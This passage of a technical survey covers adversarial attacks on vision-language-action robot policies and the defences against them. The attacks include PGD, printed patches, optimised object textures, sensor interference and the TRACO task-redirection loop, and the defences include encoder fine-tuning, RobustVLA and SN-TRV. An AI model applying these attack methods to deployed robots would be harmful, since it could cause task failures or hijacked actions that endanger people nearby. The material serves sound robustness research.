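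An attacker can change the colours on the surface of an object, such as a mug the robot has to pick up, instead of adding a patch. The gradient passes from the image back to the surface through a differentiable renderer, software that computes how the object looks from a given camera position. The colours can vary freely, but the object's shape stays fixed. The renderer can draw the same object for every camera, so the changes match across views. The attacker needs a 3D model of the object and has to know roughly where the cameras are.

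| Attack | Allowed change | Weights needed | Access to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame PGD on actions, as in Tai | Every pixel value, by up to ε | Whole policy | Altering each image before the policy receives it |
| ADVLA | The same, or only the chosen tiles | Encoders and projector | The same |
| UADA or UPA patch | Any colours inside the patch | Whole policy | Placing the patch in view or inserting it into the images |
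| EDPA patch | Any colours inside the patch | Image and text encoders | The same |
| Object texture | Any colours on the object's surface | Depends on the loss | Placing the object in view |

The per-frame attacks need access to the policy's weights and its image stream, both of which are hard to get. An attacker might reach the image stream if the policy runs on a remote computer, which OpenVLA's code supports, and they can alter images on their way there. Once a patch or texture has been printed, using it requires no access to the robot's software.

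Results for patches aren't interchangeable with results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel to ε. Wang and colleagues describe patch attacks without this limit, and the average success rate without an attack in their tests was 76.5%. Tai, however, says they used PGD at 16/255 to reduce OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%.

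## What the attacks do to vision-language-action policies

In the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA completes about three quarters of its tasks when nobody attacks it. PGD changes of up to 8/255 per pixel have reduced its success rate to zero, and so have patches that cover about 5% of the image. Other policies have held up better against patches. Few results come from real robots.

### PGD with a limit on every pixel

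ADVLA runs PGD on the visual features of each frame. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA, with 50 rollouts for each of the ten tasks in a suite. Each success rate in the table is an average over the four suites, or 2,000 rollouts. The rate without an attack is 76.5%.

| Budget ε | ADVLA steps | Success with random noise | Success under ADVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 75.8% | 60.9% |
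| 4/255 | 4 | 74.9% | 9.3% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 76.1% | 0.0% |

Random noise within the same budget made almost no difference, as with image classifiers.

The number of steps in the table grows with the budget, so the effects of steps and budget can't be separated. At 4/255, going from four steps to six lowered the success rate from 9.3% to 0%. The drop may come from a better search, or from the apparent clipping error in ADVLA's formulas, which would let extra steps exceed the budget. This error would affect the table's figures less, because four steps of 1/255 can add at most 4/255 to the random start.

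With pixel changes limited to 4/255 and four attack steps, an attack on only the 10% of image tiles that receive the most attention reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 8.6%, about the same as an attack on the whole image. OpenVLA's sensitivity therefore seems concentrated in a small part of the view, mostly around the robot arm.

The clean success rates match those of Wang and colleagues on every suite, and two of the rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 500 rollouts, so both groups probably took them from an earlier test. The rates are still plausible, since Xu and colleagues measured an average of 74.7% over three runs.

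#### Tai's rollouts

Tai attacked OpenVLA's action tokens, with ten PGD steps on each frame and the settings of the official LIBERO evaluation. Each test had only six rollouts, from two starting states in each of three tasks. These are the results on the Spatial suite, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

| Budget ε | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
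| No attack | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| 2/255 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 36–100% |
| 4/255 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 22–96% |
| 8/255 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 4–78% |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0–46% |

The interval at 16/255 is so wide because six failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time if the true success rate were 46%. The intervals overlap too much to show how quickly success falls between 2/255 and 8/255, and 5 successes out of 6 are compatible with no effect. The difference between no attack and 16/255 is much better supported. If the attack did nothing, a split as extreme as 6 of 6 against 0 of 6 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

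The intervals also assume that the rollouts are independent, and three tasks may not represent all ten in the suite. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 independent rollouts.

Tai also tested the other suites at 8/255. Successes out of six rollouts fell from 3 to 0 on Object, 5 to 2 on Goal and 5 to 0 on Long. Over all four suites, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 24 rollouts without the attack (interval 58–93%) and 4 of 24 with it (5–37%). ADVLA, by contrast, left no successes in 2,000 rollouts at the same stated budget. The two attacks use different losses, and ADVLA may exceed its stated budget, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

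### The claim of a fall from 95% to under 5%

Tai states that PGD at 16/255 cuts OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%. Two passages credit this result to Wang and colleagues, and the introduction also cites two 2025 studies, one by Yan and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues. The result doesn't come from the six-rollout tests.

The figure doesn't appear in the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper. Their attacks all use patches, and they report no experiment with a limit of 16/255. The 95% isn't there either, since their clean success rates run from 53.7% on Long to 88.4% on Object. Their abstract does mention "up to a 100% reduction" in task success, but for patch attacks.

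The 95% figure is also doubtful. Tai gives OpenVLA's clean success rate on Spatial as 95.4%, while Wang and colleagues report 84.7% and Xu and colleagues report 85.9%. One of the other two cited studies may contain the missing measurement, but until someone finds it, the fall from 95% to under 5% has no confirmed experimental source. ADVLA's results at 8/255 give better support to the more general claim that small changes to every pixel can stop OpenVLA from completing tasks.

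### Patches and object textures

Wang and colleagues made patches on the Long version of OpenVLA and tested them on all four versions, with 500 rollouts per suite. A UADA patch aimed at movement along all three axes reduced success to 0% on every suite. A UPA patch reduced success to an average of 10.3%. With a patch of random noise, OpenVLA still succeeded in 71.7% of rollouts.

A rollout counted as a failure if the robot exceeded the maximum number of steps in that suite's training data, so in some failures the robot may only have been slow. But the recorded movements suggest worse problems than delay. Under UPA, the robot's hand moved erratically and sometimes left the camera's view.

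Xu and colleagues tested their EDPA patches on three policies. They ran 500 rollouts per suite with each of three random seeds, so each success rate below covers 6,000 rollouts:

| Policy | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| Pi-0 | 2 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Success under attack varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60.3% of the time on Spatial but only 13.6% on Long, whose tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong.

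Xu and colleagues suggest that a second camera helps because it gives the policy more information. They also noticed that the patches resemble parts of a robot arm, and suspect the image encoders have overfitted to the arm's appearance. Most training images for OpenVLA show the arm from a fixed outside camera. Pi-0 also saw images from a camera on the robot's wrist from the start of its training, which may explain why it did best. But the policies differ in other ways, including their action heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras.

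Random patches did more damage to OpenVLA here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, although the patches were about the same size. This may be because Wang and colleagues kept their patches off the robot and the objects. EDPA patches seem to do more than cover part of the scene. In OpenVLA's first layer, the words of the instruction normally attend to the arm and the relevant objects. A random patch barely changes this, but with an EDPA patch, the words attend mainly to the patch.

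*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the colours on an object's surface instead. The attack needs gradients that LIBERO's simulator can't provide, so it uses a second, differentiable renderer to draw the object in the same position and lighting. It then pastes the drawn object into the simulator's image. The attacker adjusts the colour at each corner of the object's 3D mesh to push the policy's actions away from their normal values. Colours blend smoothly between corners, which is meant to keep the texture from overfitting to one policy.

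Chen and colleagues report task failure rates of up to 96.7% across four suites of manipulation tasks, though this maximum doesn't describe the typical effect. The policies were somewhat robust to ordinary colour changes and Gaussian noise, but failed much more often with the optimised textures.

### Errors on recorded frames and failed tasks

Attacking recorded frames is much faster than running rollouts, but it can't show whether errors build up or the policy corrects them. Even Tai's test over ten consecutive steps used recorded frames, so the attacked actions never affected the next frame the policy received.

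How much an action error matters depends on the task and the moment. Opening the gripper does no harm while it is empty, but drops the object if the robot is carrying one. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used patches to force one action value at a time to zero. When they suppressed movement along the x axis, the average success rate was 0.5%. Success was higher when they suppressed rotation around that axis, averaging 32.4% and reaching 62.6% on Object, because many of the tasks don't need that rotation.

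Patches that cause a larger average error can cause fewer failures. UPA patches shifted the three movement values by 14.5% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 11.4% for patches made with ordinary cross-entropy. But OpenVLA succeeded in 10.3% of rollouts with the UPA patches and in only 0.5% with the cross-entropy patches.

Tai's recorded-frame results have the same problem. The average distance between clean and attacked actions rose only from 0.72 at 2/255 to 0.92 at 16/255, while success on Spatial fell from 5 of 6 rollouts to none. The distance alone would give little indication of that drop, although the two tests also differ in how they apply PGD to the image.

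#### A robustness score that rises as the robot fails

Tai also computed a robustness score from mutual information, which measures how much the attacked action reveals about the clean one. The score subtracts a term for information about the size of the change to the image, but this term was almost zero. Each test used 200 recorded frames. On Spatial, the score and the rollout results moved in opposite directions:

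| Budget ε | Robustness score (nats) | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 4 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 1.37 | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 0 of 6 |

Mutual information between the clean and attacked actions can stay high even when every attacked action is wrong. Suppose a policy moves left on half of the frames and right on the other half, and an attack reverses every movement. The attacked movement still determines the clean one exactly, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same as without an attack, even though the robot always moves the wrong way. Mutual information measures only whether the two actions are related, not whether they are close at the moments that matter for completing the task.

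The rise from 1.26 to 1.46 is small, about two to three times the standard deviation between random seeds. It may partly reflect the estimation method, which sorts 200 pairs of actions into a grid of 256 cells for each action value. Across suites, the score rose on Object, fell on Goal and stayed near 0.9 on Long. The score is therefore a poor substitute for a success rate.

### Redirecting the robot to another task

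Most of these attacks are meant only to make the robot fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the robot complete a different task, such as turning on a stove when the user has asked it to move an object. Their method, TRACO, searches for one image change that works on every frame, either a patch or an ℓ∞-bounded pattern over the whole image.

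An attacker could record the policy carrying out the target task, then optimise the change until the policy gives the same actions on those frames under the user's instruction. But the first small error puts the robot in a position that isn't in the recording, where the recorded actions may no longer be the right ones. In one example from Ye and colleagues, three changes optimised this way had a lower action error on the recorded frames than TRACO's, but all three failed in a rollout, while TRACO's succeeded.

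TRACO therefore alternates between rollouts and PGD:

1. Run the policy with the user's instruction and the current image change, and save the states it reaches.
2. Compare the hand's position at fixed checkpoints with a successful rollout of the target task. Find the last checkpoint before the hand first strays too far.
3. At that checkpoint and the earlier ones, give the policy the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and record its output.
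4. Take several projected sign-gradient steps to bring the policy's output under attack closer to the recorded output.
5. Return to line 1. At the end, keep the change that completed the target task most often.

Suppose the hand is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 6 and 1 cm off at five checkpoints and the tolerance is 2 cm. Progress ends at the third checkpoint, even though the hand is within tolerance again at the fifth. TRACO trains on the third checkpoint to get the robot past the point where it strays, and on the first two to keep the progress already made. The loss is half the sum of the squared average errors of these two groups, so the group with the larger average error has more influence on the next training step.

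Ye and colleagues report that TRACO made redirection attacks succeed more often across policies and simulators. They tested five policies with token, regression and flow-matching action heads in the LIBERO simulator, and a sixth policy in SimplerEnv. For the whole-image attack on LIBERO, they used five pairs of tasks, each with ten object layouts for building the attack and ten new ones. They ran each policy five times per layout, for a total of 500 rollouts per policy.

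Redirection rates aren't comparable with the failure rates above. If a robot drops the user's object and then does nothing useful, Wang and colleagues count the attack as a success, while Ye and colleagues count it as a failure. A low redirection rate therefore doesn't show that the robot can still do the user's task.

### Real robots and realistic attackers

The PGD results from Zhang and colleagues and from Tai, and all the EDPA results, come from simulation. Wang and colleagues also tested a printed UADA patch on a UR10e robot arm with one fixed camera. They ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, and the attack succeeded in just over 43%. With 100 trials, the sampling error is about ten percentage points either way. Wang and colleagues give no failure rate for the same robot without the patch, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the patch caused.

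The patch was much less effective on a real robot than in simulation, where it could stop every rollout, but nobody had adapted it to the real scene. During the successful attacks, Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements that could injure someone nearby. Chen and colleagues also tested their attacks on real robots, as did Ye and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues consider per-frame PGD impractical in many physical settings, because an attacker may be unable to edit the camera's images. An attacker who can edit them may also have easier ways to interfere, such as changing the commands to the motors.

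Making a printed patch requires gradients from some model, but not necessarily from the deployed one. When Wang and colleagues made patches on the public version of OpenVLA and tested them on the LIBERO versions, the UADA patch aimed at all three axes again reduced success to 0%, and the UPA patch reduced it to 29.3%. An attacker might therefore need only the public model from which a company built its own. But the tested versions were all built from that public model, so these results are not evidence that a patch would work on an unrelated policy.

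Attacks are also possible without gradients. Tai ran Square Attack on recorded frames at 8/255, with 200 queries to OpenVLA per frame. It changed the actions by an average of 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the suite, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 under PGD. Tai did not test it in rollouts. At OpenVLA's speed on an RTX 4090, 200 sequential queries would take 34 seconds per frame, far too slow to attack a moving robot.

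TRACO computes everything beforehand, but the attacker needs the policy's weights and an environment for running many rollouts. Of the attacks tested so far, a patch made on a related public model and placed in view of the camera requires the least access to the robot.

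## Adversarial training of vision-language-action policies

Adversarial training of a VLA policy uses the same loop as adversarial training of a classifier. But a policy has several parts, and running PGD through all seven billion of OpenVLA's weights at every training step takes a great deal of computation. Researchers have put the loop in three places:

- **The image encoder.** Training keeps the embeddings of altered images close to those of clean ones, and the rest of the policy stays the same.
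- **Adapters in the language model.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen layer behaves. Training adjusts the adapters so that the policy chooses the right action even when the embeddings are wrong.
- **The action output.** The attack changes the demonstrated action instead of the image, and training makes the policy less sensitive to such errors.

Training at the action output can't restore information that an attack has removed from the image. Adapters have a similar problem because they receive only what the encoder passes on. Malik and colleagues found that in LLaVA, training the later layers against PGD helped only when the encoder was already robust.

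### Fine-tuning the encoder against patches

Xu and colleagues turned their own attack, EDPA, into a defence for OpenVLA. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, E_org, and train a second copy, E:

1. Fill a patch δ with random colours.
2. Draw a batch of 16 camera images v with their instructions.
3. Change the patch by one step of 2/255 to raise the EDPA loss, which measures how much the patch disrupts the image embeddings.
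4. Paste the patch into the images, written v ⊕ δ, and update the weights of E to reduce the loss below.
5. Return to line 2. After every 1,000 batches, return to line 1 for a new patch.

The loss in line 4 is

0.5 · ‖E(v) − E_org(v)‖₂² + 0.5 · ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E_org(v)‖₂²

The second term has the same form as the FARE loss. Unlike a FARE attacker, a patch attacker can't leave the image unchanged, so the first term is needed to keep the embeddings of clean images close to those the language model was trained on.

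As in "free" training, the attack carries over from one batch to the next. A pixel in the patch can cross its full range in 128 steps, so each patch has time to become effective before the reset. Over 50,000 rounds, the encoder trains on 50 patches, each at every stage from random colours to a finished attack. The patch and the encoder have different losses, so this is not strictly a min-max problem.

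The second term also trains the encoder to represent parts of the scene that the patch hides. If the patch covers the pot that the robot has to pick up, the target is still the embedding of an image with the pot in view. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder.

These are OpenVLA's success rates before and after the training, averaged over the four LIBERO suites:

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
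|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| EDPA | 0.0% | 34.2% |

After training, a random patch did almost no harm. The encoder also gained some protection against UADA and UPA, which were not used in training. But the averages combine suites with very different results. Under EDPA, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 60.6% of rollouts on Spatial but only 8.8% on Long.

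### Worst-case noise on the actions

In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied PGD to the policy's output actions, having found that small errors in the robot's movements did more damage than disturbances of comparable size in the images or instructions. Noise of 0.05 on an action scale from −1 to 1 cut pi-0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. Their explanation is that a policy trained on recorded demonstrations has never seen the positions that a wrong movement leads to, so one error tends to cause more.

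RobustVLA uses pi-0's training loss. Pi-0 mixes a demonstrated action a with a random number z to get τa + (1 − τ)z, where τ is between 0 and 1. It learns to output the difference u = z − a from this mixture and the camera images. The loss is (v − u)², where v is the network's output. Adding an error δ to the demonstrated action moves the mixture by τδ and the target by −δ. PGD searches for the δ between −0.03 and 0.03 that raises the loss most, and training minimises the sum of the clean loss and this worst-case loss.

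Suppose a = 0.5 and z = −0.1, so the target is −0.6, and the network outputs −0.5. The loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If the small shift in the mixture barely affects the output, δ = 0.03 moves the target further from the output, to −0.63, and raises the loss to 0.0169, while δ = −0.03 lowers the loss to 0.0049. PGD therefore returns δ = 0.03.

Guo and colleagues describe this as a penalty on outliers, the actions that the network fits worst, but the example only partly supports that description. For an error of size e, the worst-case loss is (e + 0.03)², which exceeds the ordinary loss, e², by 0.06e + 0.0009. This increase is larger for larger errors, but as a share of the ordinary loss it falls from 69% at e = 0.1 to 12% at e = 0.5, so small errors gain relatively more weight.

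OpenVLA outputs tokens, so for that policy the attack changes the demonstrated action before it is converted into bins and may move it no further than a neighbouring bin. With either policy, the attack changes the action but not the camera images in the training data. The training can make the policy's output smoother, but it doesn't show the policy what the scene looks like after a wrong movement.

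#### Choosing which disturbance to train on

RobustVLA also trains on disturbed inputs, such as noisy, rotated or shifted images and reworded instructions. At each step it picks the disturbance i with the highest value of

rᵢ + α · √(ln n / nᵢ)

where rᵢ is a running measure of how much the disturbance raises the loss, n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ is how often the method has already picked i. The first term favours harmful disturbances and the second favours neglected ones. The method then adds PGD noise of up to 8/255 to the image.

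Guo and colleagues tested pi-0 on LIBERO under 17 disturbances. The table gives average success rates for each kind, calculated from their individual results:

| Disturbance | Pi-0 | Action training only | Input training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Actions (5 types) | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Images (6 types) | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
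| Surroundings (3 types) | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

Training against worst-case action noise raised success under action noise by about eight points and changed little else. It helped most when a constant offset was added to every action value, where success rose from 23.0% to 44.9%. Most of the overall gain came from the image disturbances, many of which were included in training. With dead pixels, for example, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8% when an external force pushed the arm, a disturbance that was not included in training.

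The 76.6% measures tolerance of faults that a robot might meet without an attacker. None of the 17 disturbances is an attack optimised against the policy, so the figure can't be used to estimate success under PGD or an adversarial patch.

Guo and colleagues tested policies on a real FR5 robot arm under disturbances that included neon lighting, distracting objects, miscalibrated motors and spoken instructions in dialect. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations, pi-0 picked up a bowl in 37.5% of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65.0% and 95.0%. Each rate covers only 40 trials, but the gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

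### Training on simulated sensor attacks

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. A laser can blind the image sensor or add coloured stripes, electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image as it leaves the camera, and ultrasound can make a camera's image stabiliser blur a steady picture. The attacker needs no knowledge of the policy.

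Lu and colleagues simulated such attacks by recording the effect of some of them on real sensors and adding the recorded patterns to images and sound in the simulator. For example, they represented weak, medium and strong laser attacks by blending in a laser pattern with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These patterns can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, so training against small ℓ∞ changes would not guarantee robustness to them.

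Their defence trains a policy on clean data and then mixes in some attacked data. They report that this made policies more robust to the sensor attacks and preserved performance on clean data. They call the method adversarial training, but they describe no search for the attack that most harms the policy at its current weights, so it is closer to training on a fixed collection of image faults. A min-max version could choose the type and strength of interference that give the highest loss for each batch, much as RobustVLA chooses its input disturbances.

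### Reusing a defence on another task

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have a separate fine-tuned version for each LIBERO suite, and each version needs its own adversarial training to defend it. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from ADVLA's, asked whether a defence learned on one suite could protect the policy for another.

Let θ be the encoder weights of the Spatial policy and θᴿ the weights after fine-tuning against EDPA. The defence update is Δ = θᴿ − θ. Zhang and colleagues add Δ to the encoder weights of the Goal or Long policy and change nothing else. This requires no attack or training on the new tasks, but both encoders must have the same architecture and have started from the same weights, so that each number in Δ corresponds to the same weight in both.

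Averaging the updates from the two source suites, Spatial and Object, produces a shorter update because the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.094. Their average has a length of 7.84, while the mean of their individual lengths is 10.60. Zhang and colleagues propose SN-TRV, which multiplies the average by 10.60/7.84 = 1.35 to restore the length without changing the direction.

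The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT with an EDPA patch in each of its two camera images. Each rate comes from 500 rollouts. The attacker made the fixed patches against the undefended policy and the new patches against the policy being tested.

| Defence | Goal, fixed | Goal, new | Long, fixed | Long, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
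| Average of Spatial and Object updates | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| EDPA fine-tuning on the suite itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

A single update from the Spatial suite gave most of the benefit on Goal. SN-TRV improved on this and came close to fine-tuning on the target suite. Its clean success rate was 97.2% on Goal, the same as without the defense, and 92.4% on Long, compared with 93.2% without it.

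The size of the update matters. Adding the two updates together, which multiplies their average by 2 instead of 1.35, lowered success under fixed patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and clean success on Long to 76.8%. Factors of 1.25 and 1.41 did nearly as well as 1.35, and with 500 rollouts per figure, the gaps between 1.35 and the closer of the two are within sampling error. The results therefore support an update size in this range more than they support the exact formula.

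The method also worked on pi-0, raising success under EDPA on Long from 32.8% to 71.4%. Success on Long without the attack fell from 81.0% to 75.8%, a larger drop than for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Fixed and re-optimised patches

A fixed patch tests whether the defence stops an attack made for a different model. The patch may fail only because the defended policy has different weights. An attacker who has those weights can make a new patch, as in the adaptive attacks that broke many image defences.

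On Long, EDPA fine-tuning kept 85.2% success under the fixed patches but 43.8% under new patches, which the attacker optimised against the defended policy for the same 50,000 steps. The fixed patches therefore overstated the protection. Fine-tuning also looked clearly better than SN-TRV under the fixed patches, by 5.8 points, but under new patches SN-TRV was ahead by 2.8 points, a difference well within sampling error.

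The policy with EDPA fine-tuning still did much better than the undefended one, so gradient masking or a mismatch between patch and model can't easily explain the whole gain. But the new figures are also upper bounds on the true robustness. Zhang and colleagues optimised the patch for each camera separately and then used both at once. Optimising the two patches jointly might do more damage, as might an attack on the actions, such as UADA.

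The same uncertainty affects comparisons between papers. For OpenVLA with EDPA fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues report success rates under EDPA of 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long, while Zhang and colleagues report 60.4% and 27.6%. Both papers give the fine-tuned policy the same clean success rates, 77.2% on Goal and 51.0% on Long, so the encoders may be the same or very similar and the patches different. Zhang and colleagues used patches made against the undefended policy. Xu and colleagues don't say which policy they made theirs against, but patches made against the fine-tuned encoder would explain their lower figures.

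### Protection against a different patch attack

A patch can also be new in kind. Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD) is another patch attack, published in 2026 together with a defence called SARF (structure-aware robust fine-tuning). Zhang and colleagues tested OpenVLA with both defences under both attacks, again with patches made against the undefended policy:

| Defence | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
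|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EDPA fine-tuning | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| SARF | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SN-TRV from EDPA fine-tuning | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SN-TRV from SARF | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

Fine-tuning against EDPA gave almost no protection against AGSD, although both attacks use patches. Tests against EDPA alone would not have revealed this. The updates transferred to another policy have the same strengths and weaknesses as the defences they came from.

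SARF defends against both attacks, but its designers also created AGSD and built the defence with that attack in mind. Some of them also took part in this comparison. SARF's 73.0% was measured against fixed patches. Re-optimised patches halved the score of EDPA fine-tuning on Long, so SARF's true robustness may be well below 73.0%.

### Printed patches on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also tested pi-0 on a PiPER robot arm with two cameras. They ran 100 trials per condition on each of four tasks: picking and placing an object, opening a drawer, stacking a cube, and a longer task. SN-TRV combined updates from two tasks and protected a third task.

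| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| No defence, no patch | 68.0% |
| No defence, printed patch | 20.3% |
| One update from another task, printed patch | 27.5% |
| SN-TRV, printed patch | 45.8% |
| EDPA fine-tuning on the same task, printed patch | 48.5% |

SN-TRV recovered a little over half of the success lost to the patch. Each average covers 400 trials, with a sampling error of about five points either way. The gain from 20.3% to 45.8% is too large to be explained by that error, but the gap to task-specific fine-tuning could be. The single update helped far less than in simulation, where it raised success on Goal by 65 points.

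Zhang and colleagues give no results for the defended robot without a patch, so their trials don't show whether the defence made the robot worse at ordinary tasks. They also didn't test a harmless printed patch of the same size, so some of the drop to 20.3% may come from covering part of the scene. The patches were presumably fixed, as in all their tests not described as adaptive.

### A bound on capability plus robustness

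In these tests, clean success usually fell by less than three points after adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder. Tai nevertheless argues that a conflict is unavoidable, and offers a theorem that applies to every VLA policy.

Let X be the clean input and X̃ the attacked one, A and Ã the policy's actions on them, and A\* the action of a human expert. Tai defines capability as the mutual information I(A\*; A), or how much the policy's action reveals about the expert's. Robustness is I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), the robustness score from the tests on recorded frames, where δ is the change to the image. The theorem states that

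I(A\*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃)

H(A\*) is the entropy of the expert's action, which measures how varied it is. If the expert chose equally often among four actions, H(A\*) would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy's action can't reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know, so I(A\*; A) ≤ H(A\*).
2. The policy computes A from X and Ã from X̃. Processing can't add information, so I(A; Ã) ≤ I(X; X̃).
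3. I(A; δ) is never negative, so subtracting it can't increase the left-hand side.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't imply a trade-off. The proof bounds capability and robustness separately, then adds the bounds. A student who can score at most 100 in mathematics and at most 100 in French can total at most 200, but a better mark in mathematics need not lower the mark in French. A trade-off requires a joint bound lower than the sum of the separate ones. The two-class example of Tsipras and colleagues has such a bound, because raising clean accuracy in that example lowers the highest possible robust accuracy.

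Tai's own Proposition 1 describes a policy that reaches the upper limits on both capability and robustness. Suppose the input is 0, 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, the correct action is the same number, and the disturbance adds 0 or 1 at random. A policy that copies its input always chooses the correct action on clean inputs, so its capability is ln 4. If the disturbance changes its action from 20 to 21, the clean action can still be identified as 20. The same holds for the other inputs, so its robustness is also ln 4. The total is 2 ln 4, or about 2.77 nats, which equals the bound.

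In this example the disturbance doesn't depend on the input, whereas PGD computes its change from the image. Tai notes that the bound can't be reached exactly in that case. Capability and robustness might conflict under PGD, but nothing in the theorem makes robustness fall when capability rises.

#### How far policies are from the bound

For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the bound is also too high to constrain capability or robustness. Under PGD attacks with perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, the two together averaged about 7.8 nats, while the bound was between 2,914 and 5,996 nats, about 370 to 770 times as high. These figures use a tightened estimate of how much information the image carries. With the simpler estimate, the bound is more than 10,000 times the measured sum.

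A second version of the theorem replaces the images with the encoder's embeddings. At 8/255, this lowers the right-hand side to between 86 and 142 nats, which is still about 10 to 40 times the measured sum. This version depends on the encoder and the defence, so the budget is no longer the same for all policies.

Tai reports that none of 308 tests violated the bound. Because the bound is a proven inequality, a violation could only have come from a measurement error, so the tests are not evidence of a trade-off.

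#### A PGD-trained adapter

Tai also compared five versions of OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. One had adapters in the last four layers of the language model, trained for 5,000 steps on images from 3-step PGD at 8/255. Three others filtered the image with JPEG compression, a slight blur or a reduction to eight levels per colour. These are the results at 8/255, in nats:

| Policy | Capability | Robustness score |
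|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.54 | 1.37 |
| PGD-trained adapter | 7.54 | 0.16 |
| JPEG compression | 7.54 | 1.26 |
| Blur | 7.54 | 1.22 |
| Fewer colour levels | 7.54 | 1.25 |

The adapter was the only defence here that used adversarial training, and it had by far the lowest score. This doesn't show that the training made the policy less robust, because the undefended policy's score rose while the robot failed more often. The adapter's low score could mean that its actions under attack were unrelated to its actions without one, or that its actions had become nearly constant. A policy that always output the same action would score zero, even though no attack could change its actions.

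The policy's capability on clean images would distinguish those two cases, but the table gives 7.54 nats for all five policies. Retraining the weights or blurring the image would almost certainly change some actions, so Tai appears to have measured capability once, on the undefended policy, and reused the figure.

The training losses suggest that the adapter did change clean behaviour. Cross-entropy ended at 3.8 on clean images and 4.0 on attacked ones. If these are averages per action token, the policy typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 2%, even without an attack. Tai ran no rollouts with any of the defended policies, so we don't know whether the policy with the adapter could still complete its tasks. The comparison therefore can't show whether making a policy more robust makes it less capable.

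### What a certificate would have to cover

All these success rates depend on which attacks researchers tried. Zhang and colleagues cite one certified defence, CertVLA (2026), which is meant to counter physical visual attacks, but they don't compare it with the other defences.

Randomized smoothing certificates are poorly suited to patches. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and changing all of them by their full range gives an ℓ2 length of about 87, while the certified radii for image classifiers are typically around 0.5. A certificate for patches has to rely on the change covering only a small area.

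A robot also needs protection for a whole rollout. If its policy chooses among discrete actions, a certificate for each frame can be enough. Suppose no allowed change to any frame of a successful clean rollout can alter the policy's action, and the robot and its surroundings behave the same way each time. The attacked robot then makes the same first movement, receives the same second frame apart from the attack, and continues to match the clean rollout to the end. But this requires every certificate to be correct, and if each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 frames could be as high as 20%.

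With continuous actions, a certificate can usually guarantee only that each movement stays within some distance of the one the policy would make without the attack. These deviations can still add up over a rollout. The attacked robot would also see frames that never occurred in the clean rollout, and a certificate for the clean frames would not apply to them.

Speed is another obstacle. If a smoothing method needed 1,000 passes run one after another, certifying a single movement with OpenVLA on an RTX 4090 would take nearly three minutes.
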